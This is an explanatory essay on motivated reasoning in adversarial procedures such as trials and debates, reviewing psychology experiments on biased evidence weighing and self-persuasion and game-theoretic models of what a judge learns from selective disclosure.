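# Motivated reasoning in adversarial procedures, and when such procedures reach accurate conclusions

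## What motivated reasoning and adversarial procedures are

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties each gather and present evidence for their own side, and then someone else decides. The trial in English-speaking countries is the best-known example. Formal debates use parts of the same design, as do exercises in which an organisation assigns a group to attack the organisation's plans. In each case, people who want a particular answer control much of the evidence, and the designers hope that their disagreement will produce a more accurate answer than either side would reach alone.

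In an adversarial procedure, each side can practise selective disclosure, which means showing only the evidence that helps its own case. Suppose a car hits a cyclist at a junction, and the cyclist sues the driver over a back injury that has kept her off work for a year. Her lawyer looks for skid marks, a witness to the car's speed, and scans taken after the accident. He does not volunteer her family doctor's note of back pain two years earlier, or call the bystander who thinks she entered the junction late. The driver's lawyer looks for that note and that bystander, and for a neighbour who saw the cyclist carrying furniture in the spring, but leaves out the passenger who remembers the driver glancing at his phone. Neither lawyer has said anything false. Disclosure rules may force them to reveal some of the evidence they left out, provided the other side knows what to ask for.

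Lawyers regard this as their job. In *America's Adversarial and Jury Systems*, Walpin (2003), a New York litigator with more than 45 years' experience, describes a duty to find all the favourable evidence and to "seek, neutralize or destroy" the unfavourable. He means destroying its force in court, since destroying the doctor's note itself would be a crime. If both lawyers do the job well, the judge hears about the old back pain from one and the phone from the other. But a record of how the traffic lights were timed that day may also exist, and if each lawyer fears what it would show, perhaps nobody requests it.

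### Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and lying

The lawyers' conduct so far need not involve motivated reasoning. The cyclist's lawyer may privately think the cyclist will lose, and leave out the doctor's note knowing that it would hurt her case. Motivated reasoning begins when what people want to be true influences what they believe. The cyclist reads the old note, decides that it was about a different sort of pain, and does not feel that she is hiding anything. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), argued that people can do this only to the extent that they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications. A note recording the same injury in the same vertebra would therefore be harder to explain away.

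Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes or defends, whether or not one wants it to be true. A hospital doctor who suspects a slipped disc on the first visit, and then orders only the tests that would show one, has confirmation bias even without a stake in the lawsuit. Motivated reasoning and confirmation bias often occur together, since people tend to believe what they would like to be true, but they call for different remedies. Taking away the cyclist's financial interest might weaken her motivated reasoning but would not reduce the doctor's confirmation bias.

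A liar asserts what he believes to be false. If the driver knows he was looking at his phone and denies it, he also knows what he is hiding and roughly where somebody might find it. The threat of a perjury charge can deter him, phone records can expose him, and he could confess. These remedies mostly fail with a sincere witness whose memory or judgment has drifted. An oath to tell the whole truth does not help much when she thinks she has told it, and a judge who watches her for signs of deceit will see an honest woman. Somebody else has to look for evidence like the note, preferably somebody who wants to find it. This is a large part of why adversarial procedures include an opponent.

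In practice the categories overlap. Walpin concedes that there is a grey area between preparing a witness and inducing perjury, but he argues that preparation more often corrects a failed memory, as when a witness sees a document and remembers what really happened. A witness who has gone over her story several times with a friendly lawyer may become sure of something she was once unsure of, even if neither of them intended it.

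### Who gathers, who presents and who decides

Adversarial procedures are usually contrasted with inquisitorial ones, in which a neutral official gathers the evidence and questions the witnesses. The term "inquisitorial" covers the ordinary modern courts of much of continental Europe. Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, described how witnesses are examined under each procedure.

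In an adversarial trial, each party finds and calls its own witnesses, who have often told their story in the lawyer's office beforehand. The party that called the witness asks questions to bring out the helpful parts. The opponent then cross-examines, trying to cast doubt on the testimony or get something useful from it. The judge or jury hears one-sided accounts from the two parties in turn. The judge may also ask questions, but a higher court may reverse the judgment if the judge intervenes too much, and a judge who comes to the trial knowing nothing about the case has trouble thinking of good questions.

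In the inquisitorial version, witnesses belong to the court, and a party who coaches one comes close to committing an offence. The judge asks the witness to tell the story in his own words, then questions him, and only then lets the parties add their own questions. By that point, in Damaska's phrase, "only a few informational crumbs" remain for them. The judge needs some knowledge of the case to ask useful questions, and gets it from the dossier, a file that summarises what each potential witness knows. The parties become partisan at the end, when each sums up the evidence for its own side, and the court that questioned the witnesses then decides the case.

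How evidence is gathered before trial matters more than this contrast in the courtroom. Damaska thought the style of questioning mattered much less than who decides which facts are in issue and whether one investigation or two collects the evidence. Actual courts also mix the types. Germany's code of criminal procedure has allowed the parties to cross-examine since 1877, but Damaska reported nearly a century later that nobody did. The encyclopedia article *Adversary System* (2018) notes that most criminal cases in the United States never reach a contested trial because prosecution and defence settle them by negotiation.

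These roles also exist outside courts. An advocate is any person or AI system given the task of making one side win, or rewarded for doing so. A judge is any person or AI model that decides after hearing the parties, such as a court judge, a juror, a manager or a participant in an experiment.

### Accuracy and the other aims of a trial

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a conclusion matches the truth. Damaska responded to the claim that one procedure is better at finding truth by asking what the truth is about. He used the example of a manslaughter charge arising from reckless driving. The car's speed, the state of the road and the driver's identity are external facts, and a finding about them is true or false. What the driver knew and intended is also a matter of fact, but it is harder to establish because the court has to infer it. A ruling on whether he fell below the standard of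 care that the law demands can be correct or incorrect within a body of law, but there is no past event for it to match. Accuracy in the strict sense therefore applies only to the factual findings.

Even there, accuracy is hard to measure. Checking a court's verdicts requires knowing what really happened from a better source than the trial, and usually nobody has one. Damaska called this a formidable problem and saw simulated trials as the way around it, since the experimenter can restrict the question to external facts. The drawback is that simulated trials are artificial.

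Measuring accuracy also means counting both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, which courts by design do not do. In an invented example, 90 of 100 defendants are guilty. A court with low barriers to conviction convicts 85 of the guilty and 3 of the innocent, and so makes 8 mistakes. A court with high barriers convicts 70 of the guilty and none of the innocent, and makes 20. *Adversary System* argues more generally that high barriers protect innocent people and can lower the overall accuracy of outcomes. Defenders who accept this reply that freeing many guilty people is better than convicting a few innocent ones. That is a respectable moral position, but in taking it they admit that they are pursuing something besides accuracy.

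Fairness concerns how the procedure treats the parties, such as whether each had a proper chance to answer the other. Even a scrupulously fair hearing can end in a false finding. Acceptance is the willingness of the parties, above all the loser, to live with the result. *Adversary System* describes one school of theorists who take acceptance as the goal of the whole process and start from the premise that people accept decisions more readily when they had some control over the proceedings. A cyclist who wrongly loses may accept the judgment because her lawyer said everything she wanted said, but her acceptance doesn't make the judgment more accurate.

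American lawyers value adversarial procedure most for protecting people against the state. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (Freedman, 1998) treats the system as a set of rights to counsel, to a jury, to confront witnesses and to remain silent. It contrasts this system with courts where the defence lawyer served the government. In one Bulgarian treason trial, the defence lawyer told the court that he had to help the prosecution find the objective truth, then ridiculed his own client's defence. The court convicted the client, the state executed him, and the authorities later found that the verdict was wrong. The case shows that a lawyer's stated commitment to truth does little to ensure an accurate verdict when nobody is free to argue for the defendant. But a political trial is weak evidence of how a German court would handle a cycling accident.

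Some of Freedman's other material bears on accuracy indirectly. He repeated law professor John Mitchell's story of a town where defence lawyers kept pointing out that narcotics charges rested on the uncorroborated word of one police officer. After four acquittals, the police began to use concealed transmitters and marked money. Some of those acquitted may well have been guilty, which would make their verdicts inaccurate, but later cases came to court with better evidence. Freedman also cited Jethro Lieberman's argument that fierce defence lawyers deter prosecutors from charging people they know to be innocent. The argument is plausible, but by Lieberman's own account the effect is almost impossible to observe, because nobody sees the charges that a prosecutor decided not to bring.

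### Mill and Fuller for the clash, Frank against it

The oldest arguments for setting partisans against each other are about accuracy. John Stuart Mill, writing about public opinion rather than courts, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man who knows only his own side of a case knows little even of that, since he cannot say why the other side is wrong. Mill thought he had to hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest as well as they can, rather than from his own teachers, who would put them in their own words and attach refutations.

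Mill granted that free discussion often makes partisans worse, but thought it benefits the calmer bystander who listens to both sides. In a trial, the judge or jury is that bystander. Trials fit Mill's account less well when it comes to belief, because a hired lawyer need not believe the case. Mill plainly preferred advocates who believe what they argue, but where a view has no living defenders, he said we should invent some and supply the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find.

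Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, supplied the version that lawyers usually cite. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) defined adjudication by the way the affected party takes part, which is by offering proofs and reasoned arguments. He argued for partisan advocates because someone who investigates a dispute alone needs a working theory to decide what to ask next. Early on, the evidence seems to fit a familiar pattern, such as an exaggerated back injury, and the investigator adopts that label provisionally. He then notices the evidence that fits the label and pays less attention to the rest, so the label becomes fixed. This can happen without laziness or prejudice, simply because he has to organise the inquiry. Fuller thought two advocates prevent it by keeping the judge from settling on one reading of the case before hearing the best argument for each. In the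 terms used above, he was prescribing a remedy for the judge's confirmation bias, and his argument did not require the advocates to be unbiased themselves.

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, was the best-known opponent of adversarial trials. A chapter of his *Courts on Trial* (1949), which *The value of truth* (Bankowski, 1981) calls a "slashing attack on adversarial methods of trial", contrasts a "fight" theory of trials with a "truth" theory. Frank argued that the courtroom contest grew out of the private brawls it replaced and is still a kind of fight. In his view, lawyers aim to win, and they do not want the court to make a sound guess about the facts if it would hurt their client. So they coach their own witnesses, unsettle honest ones on the other side, and spring surprises that leave no time for an answer. Frank compared this to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation.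 He granted that zealous lawyers sometimes find evidence that a dispassionate inquiry would miss, and he wanted to keep that benefit. But he objected that lawyers on both sides equated fighting with finding the truth, when the fight often kept out or distorted vital evidence.

Fuller and Frank mostly wrote about different people. Fuller worried about the mind of a judge who works alone, while Frank worried about what lawyers do to the evidence before any judge hears it. They could both be right, but neither had measurements to show which error is larger.

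### Where bias can enter

Bias can enter when the parties search for evidence, when they present it, and when the judge decides. Bias in the search and bias in the presentation are hard for a judge to tell apart, because either can leave a fact missing. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, separated the two in an experiment. They had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in the case of a man who stabbed a friend during a fight and claimed self-defence. The experimenters told some students to serve a client, with part of their pay depending on the verdict, and told others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

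The students first bought facts about the case in five rounds, at a rising price, much as a real investigation gets more expensive the further it goes. The researchers measured diligence by the number of facts a student bought. The students then chose which facts to pass on. For each student, the researchers compared the share of favourable facts among those found with the share among those passed on. The index was zero if the two shares were the same and one if the student passed on only favourable facts. If half the facts a student found were favourable, and three-quarters of those passed on were, the student would score 0.5, because the share rose halfway from 50% to 100%.

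An opponent can correct a slanted presentation more easily than an incomplete search. If the cyclist's lawyer withholds the doctor's note, the driver's lawyer can produce it, provided she has found it. But the traffic-light record that neither side requested is absent from both accounts, and the judge has no reason to notice that it is missing.

Whoever decides a case can be biased even when all the evidence is in. A juror may dislike cyclists, trust the more fluent lawyer, or settle on a story in the first hour. Walpin rightly points out that inquisitorial judges can have these failings too. Their bias may do more damage, because they also choose the questions. A judge who reads the dossier and suspects exaggeration will ask about the furniture and may never ask about the phone. In an adversarial court, two people with opposite wishes search for the evidence and someone else decides. This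 reduces the influence of the judge's first impression on which evidence comes in, but considerably increases the influence of the parties' wishes.

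## Evidence that people reason towards the conclusion they want

The harm done by the parties' wishes depends on how strongly wishes can affect beliefs, which psychologists have debated for decades. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that the results of nearly every experiment on wishful thinking could be explained without wishes. For example, a student who blames a bad mark on an unfair exam may be protecting her pride, or she may think an unfair exam is the more likely explanation because she did well in all her earlier exams. Kunda wrote *The case for motivated reasoning* partly to answer these critics, by setting out the mental steps through which a wish could affect a conclusion.

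### How a wish affects a conclusion

Kunda distinguished accuracy goals (wanting the right answer, whatever it is) from directional goals (wanting a particular answer).

Accuracy goals generally make people think harder. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, experimenters made accuracy more important without making any one answer more attractive, often by telling participants that they would have to justify their judgments to others. These participants relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In a simulated murder trial, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to explain their verdict gave less undue weight to the evidence they heard first, but only if they were told before hearing the evidence. People who were told afterward, but before giving their judgment, were as biased as people who were never told. Kunda concluded that accuracy goals affect how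 people take in information.

Wanting to be accurate helps only if people know a better method, recognise that it is better, and can use it. In one experiment, participants who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant facts than other participants did, apparently because they thought harder about all the information they were given.

People with directional goals search memory for beliefs that support the conclusion they want, and for rules of inference that would lead to it. They may combine what they find into a new theory. If the result seems likely to persuade a dispassionate observer, they accept the conclusion. In Kunda's example, a person who wants to believe that he will do well academically remembers more of his successes than his failures, then works out why someone with his personality is suited to academic work. He doesn't notice that he searched only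 part of his memory, or that he might have justified the opposite conclusion just as easily if he had wanted to.

The injured cyclist from the earlier example could do the same with a rule. She might count an old back complaint as the same injury only if it came from the same disc, while the driver might count any previous back pain. A reasonable doctor could defend either rule, and each party picks the one that helps their case.

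A model by another psychologist, Arie Kruglanski, implies that people with different wishes follow much the same line of reasoning but stop at different points. Kunda, however, thought that a wish could also change which beliefs and rules people consider. If the cyclist merely stopped too early, more evidence from the driver's lawyer might get her thinking again. But if she has adopted a convenient rule, she will interpret the new evidence by that rule, so the lawyer has to attack the rule itself.

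People can reason towards the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable, and they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. An opponent can use this limit by producing evidence that the other side failed to recall, or by asking whether the cyclist would accept her rule about discs if the driver used it to claim for an injury to his own neck. He can also look for evidence that no reasonable rule could explain away, such as a scan from before the accident.

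The same limit suggests that an opponent will achieve less when the evidence is vague. If several respectable rules fit the facts, a party who loses one argument can switch to another. The test is also weak because the dispassionate observer is imaginary, and the reasoner decides whether that observer is persuaded. An adversarial procedure replaces the imaginary observer with a real judge, who may be harder to persuade.

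### Two invented studies of the death penalty

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the most widely cited experiment on biased weighing of evidence. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment. Half supported it and believed it deterred murder, and half opposed it and believed it did not. Every student read two studies that the researchers had made up, one finding a deterrent effect and the other finding none. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared different states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result.

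For each study, the students first read a card giving the result. They then read about the method, along with criticisms of it, and rated the quality of the research on a scale from −8 to 8. On average, supporters of the death penalty gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that did not. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. After reading the same two studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

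Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online and got very similar ratings. Participants again reported moving apart, by more than the students had. But Guess and Coppock argued that the original design could not show polarisation, because everyone read both studies and there was no control group. In a larger experiment, they randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

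Asking people how much their attitudes have changed is also a poor way to measure the change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication had found polarisation when it instead compared attitudes measured before and after people saw the evidence. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), however, described polarisation as real but infrequent.

Part of the 1979 results fits Kunda's account rather well. After reading only the card that reported a deterrent effect, opponents of the death penalty said they had moved 0.4 points towards supporting it. After also reading about the study's method and criticisms of it, they reported a shift of 0.9 points against the death penalty. The result alone gave them little basis for rejecting it, while the criticisms supplied a justification. However, the shifts are small and self-reported, and in the online replication opponents moved slightly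 further against the death penalty even after reading only the result.

The finding that people rate research more highly when it agrees with them is much more secure than the finding about polarisation. As Guess and Coppock pointed out, a person can rate a study poorly and still learn from it. For example, a juror may think the driver's medical expert did sloppy work but still lower her estimate of the cyclist's injury.

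### Does skill with numbers make the bias worse?

Advocates are usually good at arguing, so it matters whether ability reduces this bias or increases it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that ability increases the bias. They tested 1,111 American adults on numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then asked each to interpret a small table.

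In one version, the table compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* works through the problem with these figures:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with gun control (75%) and in 107 of 128 cities without it (84%), so the data favour gun control. A reader who looks only at the largest count, 223, could conclude that gun control increases crime, because the table has far more cities with gun control than without. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Other participants saw the numbers presented as results from a trial of a skin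 rash cream, which has no political meaning.

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. Numeracy helped a great deal when the problem was about the skin cream, and 75% of people in the top tenth on the numeracy test answered correctly. Only 57% of that group did so when it was about the gun ban, where numeracy helped mainly if the correct answer suited a person's politics. When the table showed that crime had fallen under the ban, highly numerate liberal Democrats were 32 percentage points more likely to see this than less numerate ones. Among conservative Republicans, the difference was only 3 points.

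Kahan and colleagues measured political bias as the gap in accuracy between people who would welcome the correct answer and people who would not. The gap was 25 points among the less numerate and 45 points among the highly numerate. They proposed that everyone starts with a quick look at the table and stops there if the answer it suggests is welcome. If that answer is unwelcome, people who are good with numbers check it and find the mistake, while others lack the skill. They thought reasoning this way could be sensible for an individual, since one citizen's mistaken view of gun control harms nobody, whereas disagreeing with all her friends may hurt her a lot.

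If this is right, choosing cleverer advocates or jurors could make some disputes worse. But the estimated difference between the two gaps was imprecise, at 20 points plus or minus 16, so the data were compatible with an effect as small as 4 points.

Later studies have mostly failed to find that more numerate people show more political bias. Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017) found a political bias in people's answers but no sign that it grew with numeracy. A post from the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether this study was a convincing replication. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson, Andersson and colleagues, used an analysis fixed in advance. It also found that answers leaned towards people's politics, but not the steady increase in bias with numeracy that the theory predicts.

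Defenders of the original result argued that the failures to replicate it came from small samples of people who happened to be available. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) addressed this objection by recruiting 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original authors had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. The study tested five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

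Numeracy improved people's answers by almost exactly the same amount whether or not they would welcome the correct one. On gun control, the original topic, the political bias was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. That difference could have been chance, but it is the opposite of what Kahan and colleagues had found. Stagnaro and colleagues reviewed the earlier attempts and counted one independent success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results, one of which was Persson's study.

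They did find a political bias overall, with people 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But this bias does not appear on every topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans. So there is reasonable evidence that people misread data in a direction that suits them, at least sometimes and to a modest extent, but the evidence that skill makes this worse is now weak.

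### Why different beliefs can look like different wishes

A more basic objection applies to all of these experiments. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty want different things to be true, but they also start with different beliefs, and even a person with no wishes would use prior beliefs to judge new evidence. Druckman and McGrath (2019) raised this objection to research on climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. They argued that people who want to be accurate may disagree about which evidence is credible, and that their answers can then look just like motivated reasoning. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argued that the usual experimental designs cannot separate the effect of wishes from the effect of prior beliefs.

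A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a study of the death penalty is either sound, in which case it always reports the truth, or worthless, in which case its result is a coin toss. Before seeing the result, two readers both think the study has a 50% chance of being sound. One supports the death penalty and thinks there is an 80% chance that it deters murder. The other opposes it and thinks there is a 20% chance. The study reports that the death penalty deters murder.

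The supporter would expect a sound study to report deterrence 80% of the time and a worthless one to report it 50% of the time. Her new probability that the study is sound is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, by Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. The opponent's is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. They now disagree about the quality of the research, even though neither of them cares what the answer is.

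Readers can also revise their beliefs about deterrence. If the death penalty deters, the study had a 75% chance of finding that it does: a 50% chance of being sound, plus a 25% chance of being worthless but right by chance. If the death penalty does not deter, the study had a 25% chance of finding that it does. The finding is three times as likely if the death penalty deters, so each reader should multiply their odds of deterrence by three. The supporter's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, and the opponent's from 1:4 to 3:4.

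| | Deterrence, before | Study is sound, after | Deterrence, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 80% | 62% | 92% |
| Opponent | 20% | 29% | 43% |

Guess and Coppock found roughly this pattern, in which people preferred the study that agreed with them but still moved in the direction of the evidence. In the example, if a second study of the same kind then reports no deterrence, the odds fall by a factor of three and both readers return to where they started. Polarisation after balanced evidence would therefore be a sign of bias here, but polarisation is the part of the 1979 result that has held up badly. The ratings have held up well, but they can be explained without assuming that people wanted a particular conclusion.

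The objection is slightly different for the gun-control table. A reader should ignore her opinion about guns when working out what the numbers show, but her expectations may affect how carefully she reads them. In the same way, a shopkeeper will recount the till if it is $500 out but not if it balances, though she could have made a mistake either way. Kahan and colleagues came across a similar effect by accident. People of all political views were about 26 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when the table showed that the gun ban had increased crime. The researchers suggested that many of them had expected the ban not to work.

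The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* makes a related criticism. On its reading of Kahan's mechanism, political identity motivates people to start or stop reasoning but does not distort the reasoning they do. This reading may be too generous to someone who checks only the answers she dislikes. Still, checking selectively is a different fault from adopting a bad rule, and an opponent who insists on a second look could correct it.

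Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate belief from politics by also asking what participants had believed about the topic beforehand. Participants were about 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer matched that belief. Controlling for prior belief reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is evidence that something besides belief contributed to the effect, but it isn't conclusive, because a survey question measures belief crudely and some of the remaining 8 points could reflect beliefs the question missed.

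### Messages that carry no information

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, removed prior beliefs from the comparison more neatly. He asked participants factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime under President Obama or the effect of refugees on violent crime. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. The computer then sent them a message saying either that the true answer was higher or that it was lower. The message came at random from True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and participants had to judge which source had sent it.

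Suppose a participant answers 40, indicating that she thinks the truth is equally likely to be higher or lower, and the message says it is higher. By her own account, True News and Fake News each had a 50% chance of sending this message. Because Thaler built the message around her estimate, it gives her no information about its source, whatever she believes and however strongly. If she still trusts the message more when it suits her party, her prior beliefs cannot be the reason.

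Thaler expressed this in terms of log odds, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log odds that the source is True News = prior log odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × motive

The likelihood ratio is the chance that True News would send the message divided by the chance that Fake News would. "Motive" is how much more attractive it is to believe that the message is true than that it is false, and φ is how susceptible the person is to that attraction. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a φ of zero. In this experiment the likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the middle term drops out. Any difference in how people judge welcome and unwelcome messages must therefore come from the last term.

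Thaler ran the experiment on about 1,000 Americans. They judged messages that favoured their party to be 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that went against it (standard error 0.6 points). The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics. Trust in messages on neutral topics was between these two levels. A preregistered replication a year later, with new participants, gave the same main results.

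On the political topics, the bias also led participants to trust false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that would have corrected them. Although the messages were uninformative, participants who changed their answers afterwards were more likely to move away from the average participant's view than towards it.

A 9-point gap is equivalent to fairly weak evidence. If trust is 54.5% for a welcome message and 45.5% for an unwelcome one, the wish has the same effect as a clue that is 1.2 times as likely to appear if the message is true as if it is false. The ratio for the invented death-penalty study above was 3. A bias of the size Thaler found would rarely outweigh one good piece of evidence, but it could matter when there is little evidence or when the same wish affects dozens of small judgments in the same direction.

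The experiment relies on participants reporting their middle estimate honestly and understanding what True News and Fake News mean. Thaler checked for problems with both and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the results. He also noted that three earlier experiments had found that people learned more from good news than from bad, while five had found no clear evidence of it. Research on memory and on the avoidance of information had given more consistent results. That research matters for adversarial procedures because the parties don't only respond to evidence they are given, but also decide what to look for and often have to remember what happened.

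### Assigning people to a side

Thaler's participants already had political views, so he could not choose what each of them wanted to be true. In a dispute, an experimenter can choose this by assigning people to sides at random. The two groups then start with the same beliefs, abilities and experience, on average. If their beliefs differ after they see the same evidence, the assignment must have caused the difference.

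*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995) used the file from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. Participants worked in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and the other as the driver, and both read the same file. Each privately guessed what a judge who had seen the same materials would award, with a small bonus for a good guess. The pair then tried to negotiate a settlement. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's figure applied.

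When participants knew their side before they read the file, those playing the motorcyclist guessed that the judge would award about $18,500 more than those playing the driver did. Both sides were guessing the same award, so their errors must have added up to at least $18,500, whatever the judge decided. Of these pairs, 28% failed to settle. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the file, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

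The second condition is useful because by the time they negotiated, everyone knew which side they were on and had the same financial reasons to win. The groups differed in whether they knew their side while reading. The result closely resembles Tetlock's finding that a warning to be accurate works only if it comes before the evidence. It suggests that much of the bias arises when people first interpret a file, deciding which facts matter and what they mean, and that they do not fully reinterpret it when they later have a reason to.

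The bias also cost the participants money, because a plaintiff who expects too much from the judge turns down offers she ought to accept. In a later study with the same case, *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked some participants to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before bargaining. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. People may take weaknesses more seriously when they have to find them themselves than when an opponent points them out.

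In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested whether experienced debaters at international competitions reason towards the conclusion they want. The organisers announce a motion, randomly assign teams to argue for or against it, and give them about 15 minutes to prepare. The debaters are skilled, want to win, and know that their side was chosen at random. The researchers asked them about facts relevant to the motion and about the strength of their side, and rewarded accurate answers.

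The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had been randomly assigned, and they became more confident in its case. The shift was smaller than in earlier laboratory studies, but it persisted when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger, and after debates in which they listened to capable opponents for about an hour. This counts against the hope that argument will correct the people who take part in it. It is less of a problem for Mill's view, because he expected the calmer bystander to benefit.

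In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) reported ten experiments with 3,104 participants. Giving people an incentive to argue for someone was enough to change their beliefs about that person's character, guilt and deserved punishment. The effect remained when the researchers paid participants for holding true beliefs. It also appeared among practising lawyers, who have professional reasons to resist persuading themselves, since a client needs to know when the case is bad. Melnikoff and Strohminger described the effect as automatic, meaning that people cannot simply decide to keep their beliefs separate from their advocacy.

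These three sets of experiments are better evidence than the political studies, because a difference in prior beliefs cannot explain the results. But the tasks were short, and a lawyer who spends two years on a case might become more biased than a participant who spends an hour on one, or less biased after losing a few cases that seemed certain. The experiments also measured what advocates believe and did not test whether a judge who hears two self-persuaded advocates decides less accurately than one who hears two detached ones.

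Even so, they change the usual picture of adversarial procedures. Fuller's argument for partisan advocates did not require them to believe their case, and defenders of trials often treat the lawyer's partisanship as a professional performance. If assignment to a side changes beliefs, then the procedure creates some of the bias it is supposed to exploit. The cyclist's lawyer may begin by leaving out the doctor's note because it would hurt her case, and end up thinking the note is irrelevant. If the rules require him to hand over relevant documents, he could then break them without realising it.

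Prosecutors have a similar problem when new evidence suggests that the defendant is innocent, because they have to assess it after months of arguing that he is guilty. Experts hired by one side may also come to favor that side. Some psychologists would expect this, because they think human reasoning evolved for arguing in groups and is biased for that purpose.

Sincere belief may also be useful, because an advocate who believes in the case might search harder for evidence, and Mill thought that such people argue best. But if lawyers can come to believe whatever case they receive, a judge can learn very little about who is right from a lawyer's evident conviction.

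The bargaining experiment suggests one practical remedy, which is to delay assigning sides. An organisation that wants two teams to argue for and against a proposal could have everyone read the same file and write down a private estimate before anyone learns their side. Courts can't easily do this, because a client normally chooses a lawyer before the lawyer has seen the evidence, and the lawyer hears the client's version of the facts first.

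## What a judge can learn from two biased parties

A judge who cannot rely on a lawyer's confidence can still rely on the evidence the lawyer presents, and can ask what the lawyer might be leaving out. Since the 1980s, economists have used game theory to work out how much a judge can learn this way. In a typical model, each party wants a particular decision and the judge wants the correct one. The economist then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

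The parties in these models know what they are hiding and why, so the results concern people who present evidence selectively but do not deceive themselves.

### Silence as bad news

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a judge may not need competition between interested parties, which is commonly believed to bring out all the relevant information. They assumed verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but cannot fake. Under that assumption, one party can be enough if the judge knows what the relevant facts are, knows what the party wants, and thinks strategically about why that party might keep quiet.

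Suppose a hospital examined the cyclist's back a month before the accident, and its report would let the judge work out how much of her disability is new. She has the report and can show it to the judge or withhold it. Depending on its contents, the correct award is $0, $25,000, $50,000, $75,000 or $100,000, and the judge initially thinks these are equally likely.

If the judge read nothing into a cyclist's silence, he would award her the average, $50,000, so any cyclist whose report supported $75,000 or $100,000 would show it. A judge who realises this knows that a silent cyclist must have one of the three worse reports, so he cuts the award for silence to their average, $25,000. Now a cyclist with a $50,000 report does better by showing it. That leaves the $25,000 and $0 reports, which average $12,500, so the cyclist with the $25,000 report shows hers as well. Only a cyclist whose report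 supports no award stays silent, and the judge awards her nothing. Economists call this process unravelling. The judge reaches the right award in every case because he assumes that a report he isn't shown supports no award.

A naive judge still awards $50,000 when a cyclist stays silent. Cyclists with the two worst reports therefore stay silent and collect that amount, and the award is too high by an average of $15,000 across the five possible cases.

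A clever judge can also get awards wrong if he does not know whether the report exists. Suppose half of all cyclists never had the examination. A cyclist with a bad report can then pretend to be one of them. The judge's best response is to award about $39,000 to anyone who shows no report. Cyclists with the two worst reports still gain by hiding them, so they get too much. Cyclists who were never examined get too little, because their correct award averages $50,000.

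Suppose the driver also has a copy of the report, and the judge is again naive. The cyclist shows the report whenever it supports more than $50,000, and the driver shows it whenever it supports less. If neither shows it, the correct award is exactly $50,000. The judge is therefore right every time without considering either party's motives. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give the general condition from Milgrom and Roberts's analysis, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

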